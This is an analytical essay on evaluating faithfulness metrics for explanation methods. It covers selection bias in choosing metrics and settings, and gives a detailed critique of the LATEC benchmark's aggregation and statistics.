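Chan and colleagues describe a paradox in their own method. To test a faithfulness metric, they need to know that one explanation is more faithful than another, but how to measure faithfulness is itself disputed. Fresz and colleagues extend this concern, noting that researchers use saliency methods to evaluate models, metrics to evaluate saliency methods, and reliability tests to evaluate metrics, with no ground truth at any level.

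The objection is stronger against passing a test than against failing one. To certify a metric because it passed, an evaluator has to rule out the many other ways it could have passed. For example, a metric that scored explanation methods by the length of their names would rank them identically on every picture, so it would pass a test of agreement between pictures. Rejecting a metric takes only one clear failure, provided that the assumption behind the test is true. When the edge detector got the best score for removing unimportant pixels, evaluators could reject the metric by assuming only that a map drawn without the network does not describe it better than maps drawn with it. This assumption could be false for a network that happens to rely on edges, but evaluators can repeat the test on other networks.

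Other rejections of metrics rest on less secure assumptions. MetaQuantus would give infidelity a lower score for getting the two-pixel example right. DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients had worse sufficiency than random importance scores on FEVER, but the scores alone don't show whether the gradients or the metric is at fault. If sufficiency is a good metric, the gradients explained that model badly. But if any explanation computed from the model must beat random numbers, as Chan and colleagues assume is very likely, then sufficiency is a bad metric.

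*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that Ju and colleagues warn against designing faithfulness metrics on the assumption that similar inputs have similar faithful explanations. The max function is a counterexample, because its gradient is correct even where it changes abruptly.

Chan and colleagues suggest basing tests of metrics on a firmer assumption by using models such as linear regression, whose correct explanation researchers can derive. Barr and colleagues ran a similar test with logistic regression, but their choice of what counted as the correct attribution partly determined which metric failed. Even when the model's computation is known, the evaluator must decide what a correct explanation of it should include.

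Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that measuring a requirement reliably does not show that it was the right requirement. For example, the two metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both score real explanations above random ones in about three quarters of the pairs, but they rank x1 and x3 in opposite orders for the max function. Telling real explanations from random ones is an easy test, and a metric that usually passes it may still be no help in choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients.

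## How can the choice of metrics decide which method wins?

A researcher comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients can choose from many metrics, and tests of those metrics give little reason to prefer one over another. Yet the choice can decide which method wins. *Selection bias* occurs when the choice of metrics, methods, data or settings distorts a result, intentionally or not.

### The choices open to an evaluator

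An evaluator makes at least seven choices before there is a result to report.

| Choice | Two options that a reviewer would probably accept |
|---|---|
| Competing methods | Grad-CAM and LIME, or Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients |
| Metrics | Insertion, or Deletion |
| Metric settings | Removing 28 pixels at a time, or 56 |
| Baseline value | Black, or blur |
| Data | Everyday photographs, or retinal scans |
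| Models | A convolutional network, or a transformer |
| Aggregation | Averaging the scores, or averaging the ranks |

Two options for each choice already allow 2⁷ = 128 different evaluations.

When methods are compared by average rank, even the choice of competitors can change which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose method A beats method B on two of three metrics. If only these two are compared, A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67, so A wins. Now suppose the comparison also includes two methods that score between B and A on the third metric and worse than both on the others. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B now wins, although neither method's scores have changed.

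The choice of reference point can also matter outside research. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Official guidance gives two example methods for lenders that use points-based scoring. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. People who just passed average 40 and 35, so the main reason under the first method is income. All applicants average 45 and 60, so under the second it is credit history.

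This can happen without any intention to mislead. A developer whose new method scores badly may reasonably suspect the baseline value, try another, and stop when the score looks right. The developer would not have made the same check if the first score had been good, so the final results tend to favour the new method. Copying the settings of an earlier study avoids this search but carries over any bias in those settings.

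### What chance alone would produce

Suppose 17 methods are equally good and each metric ranks them at random, independently of the other metrics. The probability that one metric places a given method in the top three is 3/17, or 18%. With 11 metrics, the probability that at least one does so is much higher:

1 − (14/17)¹¹ ≈ 0.88

The developer of an unremarkable method could therefore usually find a metric on which it did well. Reporting three favourable metrics instead of one is only a partial safeguard, because such a method still has a 30% chance of placing in the top three on at least three of the 11 metrics.

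Real metrics are correlated, which lowers these figures. If the 11 metrics were equivalent to five independent ones, the probability of at least one top-three place would be 62%. If they all produced the same ranking, it would be 18%.

LATEC evaluates 17 methods on 11 faithfulness metrics. In the image results published by Klein and colleagues, 14 methods rank in the top three on at least one metric, and eight rank first on at least one. Random, independent rankings would produce about 15 and about eight, respectively. The rankings are not random, however, since LIME, for example, never ranks higher than ninth. Some methods rank consistently low, but most developers could still find at least one metric on which their method does well.

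### Opposite conclusions from the same table

The clearest case in LATEC's image results is relevance-filtered attention, the attention method that uses LRP.

| Metrics reported | Ranks out of 17 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping, Region Perturbation, ROAD | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, IROF, Sufficiency | 16, 16, 17 | 16.3 |

Two publishable papers could draw opposite conclusions about the method, both from correct numbers. A paper with the first three metrics could present it as the most faithful of the 17, and could add that ROAD was designed to correct a known flaw in removal tests. A paper with the other three could present it as one of the least faithful. It could defend its metrics as more varied, because Faithfulness Correlation uses the attributions' values, IROF removes whole segments of the picture, and Sufficiency removes nothing.

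These are the most extreme trios for this method, but less extreme ones can also change a result. Over all 11 metrics, Expected Gradients has a better average rank than relevance-filtered attention, 5.9 against 7.5. Expected Gradients has the better average in 113 of the 165 possible trios, relevance-filtered attention has it in 47, and the two tie in five. An evaluator who picked three metrics at random would therefore reverse the overall order more than a quarter of the time.

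The choice of models may contribute to this case. Attention methods work only on transformers, so their ranks come from one network, while most other methods' ranks combine results from three. All three attention methods rank between 14th and 17th on Faithfulness Correlation, IROF and Sufficiency, possibly because explanations of the transformer tend to score badly on these metrics, whichever method produces them.

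### What 18 earlier studies concluded

Klein and colleagues compared 18 earlier studies that evaluated explanation methods on images. Two used no metrics and judged the explanations by eye. Four used one metric, four used two, six used three, and two used four. Each study evaluated between 2 and 11 methods, not counting variants, with a median of 5. Eleven assessed only faithfulness. Only one covered faithfulness, robustness and complexity, using three metrics in total.

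The 18 studies contradict one another on some methods, and Klein and colleagues give Grad-CAM as an example. In their own image results, Grad-CAM is average on faithfulness and good on robustness. Its rank on individual faithfulness metrics ranges from 3rd on IROF to 12th on Deletion and Sufficiency, so studies that used one or two metrics could easily have disagreed about it. The studies also differed in data, models and settings, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences from those of the choice of metrics.

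LATEC's results also contradict some earlier findings that Kernel SHAP and LRP are highly faithful and that Integrated Gradients is not. Klein and colleagues point out that the study in favour of Kernel SHAP used smaller images. None of the 18 studies tested Expected Gradients, which was among the best methods in LATEC for faithfulness and robustness.

The contradictions have continued. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a new explanation method and compares it with 14 existing ones on images. It uses two of LATEC's three image datasets, the same three types of network, and ten metrics, eight of which share a name with one of LATEC's. LRP placed 15th of 17 in LATEC's average faithfulness ranks, but in *DeepFaith* it had the best average rank of the 14 existing methods on both convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

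Part of the difference may come from the transformer, because LATEC's ranks combine all three networks and LRP did badly on the transformer in the newer study too. Guo and colleagues also scored patches of the image instead of single pixels, and their "infidelity" is a correlation, so it no longer tests whether the attributions have the right size. A reader who saw only the names of the datasets, networks and metrics would not expect the two studies to disagree.

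### Searching for favourable settings

An evaluator can change which method wins by changing a metric's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats this as a deliberate attack and searches for the settings that most favour a chosen method. It targets faithfulness metrics because they usually have at least three settings to choose, whereas metrics that check whether a map falls inside a marked region usually have one or none.

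Their metric works like Deletion, so a lower score is better. They varied three settings, each within a range that other researchers commonly use:

- the number of pixels removed per step (14, 28 or 56 for small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet)
- the replacement (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur)
- whether to normalise the attributions first

This gives 18 combinations. If normalising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, it doesn't change the order of the pixels, so it cannot affect this metric. Only nine of the combinations would then be different tests.

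Changing only the replacement reordered the methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With uniform noise, Vanilla Gradient scored 20.23, Kernel SHAP 23.94 and LRP 25.19 (lower is better). With blur, they scored 22.96, 24.87 and 19.31, so LRP moved from last to first.

The next table shows which method scores best on each dataset, first under settings typical of the literature and then under settings chosen to favour each of the three methods in turn. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothes and PneumoniaMNIST contains chest X-rays.

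| Dataset | Typical settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour Vanilla Gradient | Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Vanilla Gradient | LRP | Vanilla Gradient | Vanilla Gradient |
| FashionMNIST | Vanilla Gradient | Vanilla Gradient | Vanilla Gradient | Vanilla Gradient |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Vanilla Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet | Vanilla Gradient | Vanilla Gradient | Vanilla Gradient | Vanilla Gradient |

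Any of the three methods could win on the chest X-rays, but Vanilla Gradient stayed first in every search on FashionMNIST and ImageNet. The attack therefore has limits, at least with these settings. Some of the wins were narrow. On the X-rays, Kernel SHAP beat Vanilla Gradient by 19.55 to 19.95 (lower is better) under one set of settings and lost by 19.99 to 19.61 under another. On ImageNet, where the test used only 100 images, the search reduced Kernel SHAP's deficit from 3.79 points to 0.45, which an evaluator could have called a tie.

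Wickstrøm and colleagues also chose settings separately for each method, which lowered LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. Changing the settings also changes the scale of the scores, so 7.86 can't be meaningfully compared with the rival methods' scores under typical settings, 20.23 and 23.94. A paper that printed these numbers side by side would make LRP seem to win easily. With its own best settings, Vanilla Gradient scored 6.80, lower than LRP.

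To prevent evaluators from picking one favourable combination of settings, they rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks, a procedure they call Mean Resilience Rank. With three methods, 0 means always first and 0.67 means always last. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Vanilla Gradient 0.41.

The results of the remedy and the attack are hard to reconcile. Vanilla Gradient had the best ImageNet score in all four columns of the table, yet its average rank on ImageNet was the worst of the three methods, at 0.41. Other methods must therefore have beaten it under many of the remaining settings, although the searches for settings that favoured those methods found none where they won. Either the searches missed such settings or the published averages contain an error, perhaps a reversed ranking.

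The procedure also requires someone to choose earlier, when deciding which settings belong in the set. An evaluator could add several kinds of blur to help a method that does well with blur. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, that the amount of computation rises quickly, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared.

### Training on the metrics that will judge

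A developer can also design an explanation method to score well on a given metric. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its method searches directly for explanations that score well on the two combined, keeping only the most promising candidates at each stage. Even the simplest version of the search outperformed LIME, the best of the existing methods, and ran more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these metrics as measures of quality has no reason to use another method.

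That conclusion follows if the user wants comprehensiveness and sufficiency for their own sake. If the user is only using them to approximate faithfulness, a high score is weak evidence that a method optimised for them is faithful, as with explanations designed to minimise infidelity.

DeepFaith applies the idea to ten metrics at once. Guo and colleagues first run existing explanation methods on each training input and remove near-duplicates. They then score the remaining explanations on ten faithfulness metrics and discard any explanation that falls below a cut-off on any metric. The cut-off removes roughly the worst 13% to 22%, depending on the task. An explainer network learns to reproduce the surviving explanations. Later in training, it learns to score well on a correlation that is essentially Faithfulness Correlation.

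The explainer is then scored on the same ten metrics. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, DeepFaith had the best average rank in ten and tied for first in the other two. The test used new inputs, so the explainer had not simply memorised its training explanations, but reusing the metrics means the test cannot show that the advantage extends to other metrics.

A good average rank can also hide poor results on individual metrics. DeepFaith had the best average rank of 15 methods, 3.4, when the task was to explain a transformer's classifications of retinal scans. Yet it ranked first only on Insertion, and it came fifth on Faithfulness Correlation and tenth on Faithfulness Estimate. On the other eight metrics, including Insertion, it ranked between first and fourth. Kernel SHAP came second with an average of 4.2, even though Guo and colleagues gave it only ten samples per image. Ten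 samples are too few to determine separate attributions for 196 patches, so a fairer test with more samples might have changed the winner.

Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the metrics to agree. They prove that an attribution is optimal on all ten metrics if it correlates as well as possible with the changes in output for every collection of feature sets, and they describe this attribution as a form of ground truth. The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, but none does for the function max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1). Removing x3 alone lowers the output more than removing x2 alone, so x3 would need a larger attribution than x2. But removing x1 and x2 together lowers the output by 1, while removing x1 and x3 together lowers it by 0.5, so x2 would need a larger attribution than x3.

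The experiments suggest that the metrics have something in common. Adding the correlation goal to the training improved the average score on all ten metrics, including those that use only the order of the features, in each of the four tasks for which the main text reports this comparison. The evidence would be stronger if the same ten metrics had not also been used to select the training explanations.

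For a more independent test, an evaluator could use Pixel Flipping, ROAD and LATEC's version of Sufficiency, which are not among the ten, though Pixel Flipping would add little to Deletion, which is. An evaluator could also change the classifier and check whether the explanations change. DeepFaith's explainer does not use the classifier after training, so it would return the same maps for the altered classifier until someone retrained the explainer.

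## How does LATEC turn scores into rankings?

DeepFaith proposes a method and selects the metrics used to evaluate it. Klein and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, ran all 17 methods in LATEC through the 20 metrics and published every rank, so anyone can look up the ranks that a selection of favorable metrics would leave out. But the benchmark produces far more scores than a person can read, and each step in condensing them loses some information.

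### From data to 378,000 scores

LATEC has six stages. An evaluator picks a kind of data, a dataset, a network, an explanation method and a metric, then analyses the resulting rankings. The data can be images, volumes (three-dimensional medical scans made of voxels) or point clouds (sets of points in space that trace an object's surface).

| Kind of data | Datasets | Convolutional networks | Transformer |
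|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, OCT (retinal scans), RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | ResNet50, EfficientNet-b0 | DeiT |
| Volumes | AdrenalMNIST3D, OrganMNIST3D, VesselMNIST3D | 3D ResNet18, 3D EfficientNet-b0 | Simple3DFormer |
| Point clouds | CoMA (faces), ModelNet40 and ShapeNet (objects) | PointNet, DGCNN | PC Transformer |

Klein and colleagues used three networks for each dataset, 27 in total. Accuracy was at least 99.7% on the retinal scans but about 80% on the adrenal volumes. The three ImageNet networks came pretrained, and the team trained the other 24 themselves. They trained each of these once, from a single random seed, with the best settings they found, so the rankings leave out the variation between equally good networks that appeared in the electrocardiogram study.

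Fourteen of the methods work on both convolutional networks and transformers: Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Vanilla Gradient, Gradient×Input, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, LRP, and the class activation methods Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM. The other three, raw attention, rollout and relevance-filtered attention, need a transformer. Klein and colleagues left the three class activation methods out of the point cloud tests because they were difficult to adapt to the more complex networks.

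| Criterion | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness (11) | Deletion, Insertion, Pixel Flipping, Region Perturbation, ROAD, IROF, Infidelity, Faithfulness Estimate, Faithfulness Correlation, Monotonicity Correlation, Sufficiency |
| Robustness (6) | Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity, Continuity, Relative Input, Output and Representation Stability |
| Complexity (3) | Sparseness, Complexity (entropy), Effective Complexity |

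The number of combinations follows from these lists. For images and volumes, each dataset has two convolutional networks with 14 methods each and one transformer with 17. For point clouds, the method counts are 11 and 14.

Images: 3 × (2 × 14 + 17) × 20 = 2,700

Volumes: 3 × (2 × 14 + 17) × 20 = 2,700

Point clouds: 3 × (2 × 11 + 14) × 20 = 2,160

Klein and colleagues scored each of the 7,560 combinations on 50 inputs, which gives 378,000 scores. They used the same 50 inputs for every method and network on a given dataset, so no method benefits from an easier sample.

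LATEC's Sufficiency metric checks whether inputs with similar maps get the same label. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Klein and colleagues point out that a sample of 50 or 100 of its pictures will almost never contain five to ten with the same label. They therefore compare each map with all the maps they computed for the dataset, at most 1,000 per method and network. Even with 1,000 pictures, each would share its class with only about one other on average, if the classes are equally common.

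### The same metric in three dimensions

Most of these metrics were designed for two-dimensional images, so Klein and colleagues had to adapt several of them. For example, on volumes and point clouds, LATEC's version of ROAD fills gaps with Gaussian noise instead of using the neighbouring pixels, and its version of Insertion starts from noise instead of a blurred image.

Removing a point from a cloud is harder because point-cloud networks take a fixed number of points, so LATEC moves the point to the centre of the object instead. Klein and colleagues compare this to black padding in an image and saw no sign that it produced out-of-distribution inputs. IROF works on segments of similar pixels, so for point clouds the software groups the points into 16 clusters, a number Klein and colleagues chose by looking at examples.

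Some metrics in LATEC also differ from their original definitions. For example, LATEC computes Continuity by shifting the input along one axis in steps and reducing the results to a correlation, while the original definition searches for the worst-case ratio.

These adaptations make the 3D tests possible but complicate comparisons between kinds of data. If a method ranks high on ROAD for images but low for volumes, it may explain volumes less well, or the new way of filling gaps may suit it less.

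### Five steps from scores to ranks

| Step | Protects against | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the scores within each metric and dataset | One dataset dominating because its scores are larger | Whether every method did badly on that dataset |
| Take the median over the 50 inputs for each dataset and network | A few extreme scores | How often, and how badly, a method fails |
| Average the medians over datasets and networks | A result that holds for only one network or dataset | Differences between networks and datasets |
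| Rank the methods within each metric | Metrics with different units or very skewed scores | The size of the gaps between methods |
| Report the mean, median and standard deviation of the ranks for each criterion | Dependence on a single metric | Which metrics favoured the method |

Klein and colleagues also print the individual ranks, so readers can recover what the last step discards.

Normalisation matters because the same metric can have a different range on each dataset. When a classifier can no longer recognise a heavily altered input, its output tends towards 0.5 with two classes but can fall close to zero with 45. The area under a removal curve is therefore larger for the adrenal volumes, which have two classes, than for a task with many classes, even if the explanations are equally good.

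The median doesn't reflect failures that affect fewer than half of the inputs. Suppose method A scores 0.80 on 30 pictures and 0 on the other 20, while method B scores 0.75 on all 50 (higher is better). A has the higher median, 0.80 against 0.75, although its mean is only 0.48. A hospital would probably prefer B. Tomsett and colleagues found that rankings varied widely from picture to picture, so the median could hide such failures in practice.

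The third step takes a mean, so a single combination of dataset and network can still decide the order. If method A has a median of 0.60 and method B 0.55 in eight of the nine image combinations, but A has 0.10 and B 0.70 in the ninth, B has the better average, 0.57 against 0.54. Klein and colleagues call their procedure "aggregate-then-rank". Ranking the methods in each combination first and then averaging those ranks would put A ahead.

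Averaging across networks also affects how attention methods compare with the rest. Suppose that on some metric, an attribution method scores 0.8 on each of the two convolutional networks and 0.5 on the transformer, while an attention method, which can explain only the transformer, scores 0.6. The attention method ranks lower, with an average of 0.6 against 0.7, even though it scores higher on the only network both can explain. Normalising within each metric and dataset does not prevent this, because it leaves the differences between networks in place.

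The fourth step produces 17 ranks per metric for images, 17 for volumes and 14 for point clouds, which makes 48 × 20 = 960 ranks across the 20 metrics. Klein and colleagues report 1,260 averaged combinations, which is 7,560 divided by six. That does not fit their design, which averages over nine combinations of dataset and network for most methods and three for attention methods.

Occlusion shows why the last step reports the spread of the ranks. Its 11 faithfulness ranks on images are 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 14, 15 and 16. The mean of 9.3 and median of 10 would suggest an average method, but most of the metrics place it near the top or near the bottom. The standard deviation of 5.1 reflects this split. Klein and colleagues use the standard deviation to measure *rank disagreement*, the spread of the ranks that different metrics of one criterion give to the same method.

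LATEC marks a standard deviation as low if it falls in the lowest 15% for its criterion, and as high if it falls in the highest 15%. These labels are relative, so even if the metrics disagreed badly about every method, the 15% with the least disagreement would still count as low.

LATEC tests whether two methods differ by comparing their ranks with a Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. The paper warns that the test has limited power. For complexity, each method has only three ranks, so the smallest two-sided p-value the exact test can give is 0.1. The test also ignores the fact that each metric ranks both methods. If A ranks 1, 5 and 9 and B ranks 2, 6 and 10 on the same three metrics, A ranks better on every metric, but the test treats the ranks as two separate groups, which overlap almost completely.

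### Do the metrics agree more than chance would?

A standard deviation of 5.1 is easier to interpret next to the value for random ranks. If a metric gave a method any rank from 1 to n with equal probability, the standard deviation would be:

SD of random ranks = √((n² − 1) / 12)

For 17 methods, this is √24 ≈ 4.90. Occlusion's faithfulness ranks on images are therefore slightly more spread out than random ones.

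Klein and colleagues test for agreement with a one-sided Levene test, which compares how far the values in two groups lie, on average, from their own group's centre. The ranks from 1 to 17 lie an average of 4.24 places from their centre, which is 9. Occlusion's 11 ranks lie an average of 4.61 places from their own mean, so the test could not find them less spread out than random ones. LIME's ranks range from 9 to 17, and their average distance is 2.53. With the ranks from 1 to 17 as the comparison group, this gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, below the threshold of α = 0.1 that Klein and colleagues use, so the metrics agree that LIME does badly.

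These examples use the final image ranks. Klein and colleagues instead run the test separately for each dataset and network, which gives nine tests per criterion for most methods on images, and report the share that pass. Occlusion passed none of its nine faithfulness tests, while Expected Gradients passed all nine. Averaged over the 17 methods, the share was 44% for faithfulness, 40% for robustness and 100% for complexity. The published faithfulness share for each attention method is 17%. These methods have only three tests each, which cannot produce that share, so the calculation must have differed somehow for them.

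With α = 0.1, about one test in ten would pass even if the ranks were random, so a method's passing one test of nine is not evidence that the metrics agree. Failing the test does not prove that they disagree, since there may be too few ranks to establish agreement. This affects robustness, which has six ranks, more than faithfulness, which has eleven, because fewer ranks have to lie closer together to pass.

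Metrics can also agree because they measure nearly the same thing, as the three relative stability metrics do. Including all three reduces the spread of the six robustness ranks without adding much evidence.

Klein and colleagues also conclude that the network, the dataset and the kind of data have no substantial effect on disagreement, because the average standard deviations are similar. But the networks have different numbers of methods to rank, and the spread of random ranks grows with the length of the list. The table compares the average standard deviations for faithfulness with the value expected from random ranks for each list.

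| Network | Methods ranked | SD of random ranks | Average SD between faithfulness metrics | Share of random value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 14 | 4.03 | 3.35 | 83% |
| EfficientNet-b0 (images) | 14 | 4.03 | 3.31 | 82% |
| DeiT (images) | 17 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 70% |
| PointNet (point clouds) | 11 | 3.16 | 2.90 | 92% |
| DGCNN (point clouds) | 11 | 3.16 | 2.97 | 94% |
| PC Transformer (point clouds) | 14 | 4.03 | 3.55 | 88% |

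On this comparison, the metrics agreed noticeably more about explanations of DeiT than about explanations of the two convolutional networks for images. For PointNet and DGCNN, they agreed barely more than they would by chance. The observed standard deviations were 2.90 and 2.97, while eleven random ranks would give an average of about 3.0. That average is not 3.16 because the formula measures the ranks' distance from their own mean.

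The conclusion that disagreement is much the same everywhere therefore seems too strong to me. The ranks do differ by about the same number of places, but a difference of three places is a larger disagreement in a list of 11 than in a list of 17.

### Choices that remain

Klein and colleagues still had to choose which 20 metrics to use. They selected standard metrics from widely used software, mainly Captum and the explanation-evaluation library Quantus, and tried to include varied interpretations of each criterion. This makes it harder to pick metrics to get a particular result. But a metric can be popular without being valid, and some of these metrics scored poorly in MetaQuantus. Klein and colleagues left out tests of whether a map falls inside a marked region, because they need annotations, and tests of axioms, because some do not apply to every method.

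The selection of metrics also determines how much weight each approach gets. Each metric counts equally in the average rank, and six of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore features in order of importance, so this approach makes up 55% of the faithfulness average. Grouping similar metrics first and giving each group equal weight would produce different averages from the same ranks.

#### Metric settings

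Klein and colleagues started with the suggested settings from Quantus or the original papers. They changed a metric's settings if its scores collapsed to nearly the same value, were almost uniform, or barely distinguished the explanation methods. The final settings sometimes differ widely between datasets. For the Local Lipschitz Estimate, the noise added to the input has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet but 0.0002 on the retinal scans. For Insertion, the strength of the starting blur is 5 on ImageNet, 40 on the aerial scenes and 120 on the retinal scans.

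They finished this tuning before they began to analyse the rankings, and changed nothing afterwards. This guards against the search for favourable settings that Wickstrøm and colleagues describe, but not completely, because an evaluator who checks whether a metric separates the methods can also see which method is ahead. The tuning also assumes that the methods should differ. If two methods are equally faithful, a metric should not separate them, and adjusting it until it does could turn noise into a ranking.

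#### Method settings

Klein and colleagues chose the settings of the explanation methods by looking at maps of five inputs per dataset. The main text describes tuning for each dataset, but the appendix gives one group of settings for each kind of data, on the grounds that they transferred well and needed only minimal adjustment. Choosing by eye avoids tuning the methods on the metrics used to score them, and is probably what most users do, but it may favour plausible maps over faithful ones.

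To check whether settings affect the scores, LATEC tried three groups of settings for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on ImageNet. Most tests found no significant change. The exception was the amount of noise in Expected Gradients, which significantly affected its complexity and robustness scores.

This check did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP, for which the number of altered copies of each input looks especially important. Both methods use only ten. They divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square regions and estimate an attribution for each using lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and normally leaves no more nonzero coefficients than there are copies. At least 186 regions then get no attribution. The two methods' ranks on images therefore reflect how they perform with very few copies and may be a poor guide to how they would perform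 with thousands.

The same setting can mean different things on different data. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and several other methods use a baseline value of 0, which is black on the retinal scans. On the aerial scenes, 0 stands for an average colour, because the software first subtracts that colour from each pixel.

#### Positive attributions only

Grad-CAM and attention maps show only positive importance, while methods such as Integrated Gradients can also mark features that lower the output. To compare them, Klein and colleagues keep only positive attributions. They then normalise each map, because some metrics use fixed thresholds or noise levels that depend on the map's scale.

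This treats the families of methods alike but removes correct information from some of them. Take the model f = 3·x1 − x2 at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0. The output is 2, and the exact contributions are 3 and −1. Removing both features lowers the output by 2, the sum of these contributions. Setting the negative value to 0 changes the attribution to (3, 0), which predicts a fall of 3, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1. If normalisation then divides the attribution by its largest value, the result is (1, 0), which predicts that removing x1 alone will lower the output by 1 instead of 3.

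This is especially a problem for infidelity, because normalised maps no longer express contributions in units of the output. Monotonicity Correlation also loses the benefit of using absolute values, because once the negative values are gone, a patch of forest that strongly lowers the score for "runway" looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

### What others can reuse

Klein and colleagues released the saliency maps, scores and code, so other researchers can start at any stage without repeating the earlier ones. The public dataset has 326,790 maps, of which 18,900 belong to the 50 inputs chosen for scoring, leaving many for further tests. Klein (2024) released the trained weights in *LATEC*, a record in ETH Zurich's research archive, under a licence that allows reuse with credit. The release leaves out the ImageNet weights because they were already public.

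A researcher can compute a new complexity metric from the stored maps alone. A new faithfulness metric usually also requires the networks, to measure how their outputs respond to altered inputs. For a new robustness metric, the researcher must run the explanation methods again, because the stored maps do not cover slightly changed inputs.

Researchers can use the stored scores to undo some of the steps. They can replace the median with the mean, count how often each method fails, restrict the comparison to transformers, or check whether the gap between two neighbouring ranks is large or negligible. Keeping only positive attributions and giving LIME ten copies are harder to undo because their effects are already in the maps. Researchers can also add a new method, but its scores can change the ranks of the other 17.

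The files may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but Klein and colleagues advise against shrinking them by storing each number with 32 bits instead of 64. When they tried this, rounding turned some maps entirely to zero and made some metrics return infinite or undefined scores.

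## What did LATEC find, and how far do its rankings hold?

Klein and colleagues' main practical advice from LATEC is to try Expected Gradients first. They report that it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. In their account, rankings carry over well between datasets and networks but not between kinds of data, and the metrics disagree especially strongly about attention methods. The published ranks support some of these findings much better than others.

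### Agreement about the worst methods

Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. The table gives the share of tests on images that found such agreement, for the three methods with the most agreement and the four with the least.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 78% | 100% | 89% |
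| DeepLIFT SHAP | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| Expected Gradients | 100% | 33% | 77% |
| ScoreCAM | 11% | 22% | 28% |
| Occlusion | 0% | 33% | 27% |
| Gradient×Input | 22% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | 22% | 0% | 26% |

For the last four methods, the metrics agree more than chance in only about 27% of cases. Complexity raises this average because every method passes every complexity test. For faithfulness and robustness alone, the share is about 14%, compared with about 10% if the ranks were random.

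High agreement on a method can mean that nearly all the metrics rank it low. This is the case for Kernel SHAP, whose average rank is 14.3 out of 17 for faithfulness and 14.5 for robustness.

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree as a whole, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

W = 12·S / [m²·(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of metrics, n is the number of methods, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each method's total rank and the average total. With 11 metrics, random rankings give a W of about 0.09. The table applies the formula to LATEC's published faithfulness ranks.

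| Ranks compared | S | W | Probability of at least this much agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all 17 methods | 14,196 | 0.29 | Below 0.1% |
| Images, without LIME, Kernel SHAP and LRP | 3,046 | 0.11 | About 26% |
| Point clouds, all 14 methods | 2,786 | 0.10 | About 34% |

On images, the metrics agree that LIME, Kernel SHAP and LRP do badly, but barely agree on the order of the other 14 methods. For those 14, W is close to the value expected from random rankings. Leaving out the three methods with the clearest results was bound to lower W, but someone choosing a method would be choosing among the other 14. On point clouds, W is close to its random value even with every method included.

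The probabilities assume that the metrics are independent. Some metrics use nearly the same procedure, which tends to raise W, so the evidence of agreement is probably weaker than it appears in the table.

### Is Expected Gradients the top method?

The next table gives the average rank of Expected Gradients for each criterion, with its place among all the methods in brackets.

| Kind of data | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
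|---|---|---|---|
| Images (17 methods) | 5.9 (2nd) | 4.2 (1st) | 17.0 (17th) |
| Volumes (17 methods) | 7.0 (4th) | 5.3 (2nd) | 7.0 (7th) |
| Point clouds (14 methods) | 8.0 (joint 8th) | 7.5 (8th) | 10.3 (11th) |

The recommendation is reasonable for images and volumes if the user does not mind complex maps, but not for point clouds, where Expected Gradients ranks in the middle or lower half on all three criteria. On the two point-cloud networks that are not transformers, it ranks last of 11 methods for faithfulness and complexity, and tenth for robustness. "Consistently" is too strong a word for these results, though Klein and colleagues do acknowledge that no method ranks high on every criterion and every kind of data.

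Even on images, DeepLIFT SHAP has a better average rank for faithfulness than Expected Gradients, 4.8 against 5.9. The difference is small, since DeepLIFT SHAP ranks higher on six of the 11 metrics and Expected Gradients on the other five. The order also depends on how the results are combined. When Klein and colleagues separate the image results for convolutional networks from those for the transformer, Expected Gradients comes first for faithfulness in both lists. When they separate the results by dataset, its average ranks are 6, 6 and 5, against 6, 7 and 7 for DeepLIFT SHAP. Expected Gradients leads or ties in each of these breakdowns but loses overall, apparently because the main table averages the scores before ranking them, while the separate tables rank the scores before averaging.

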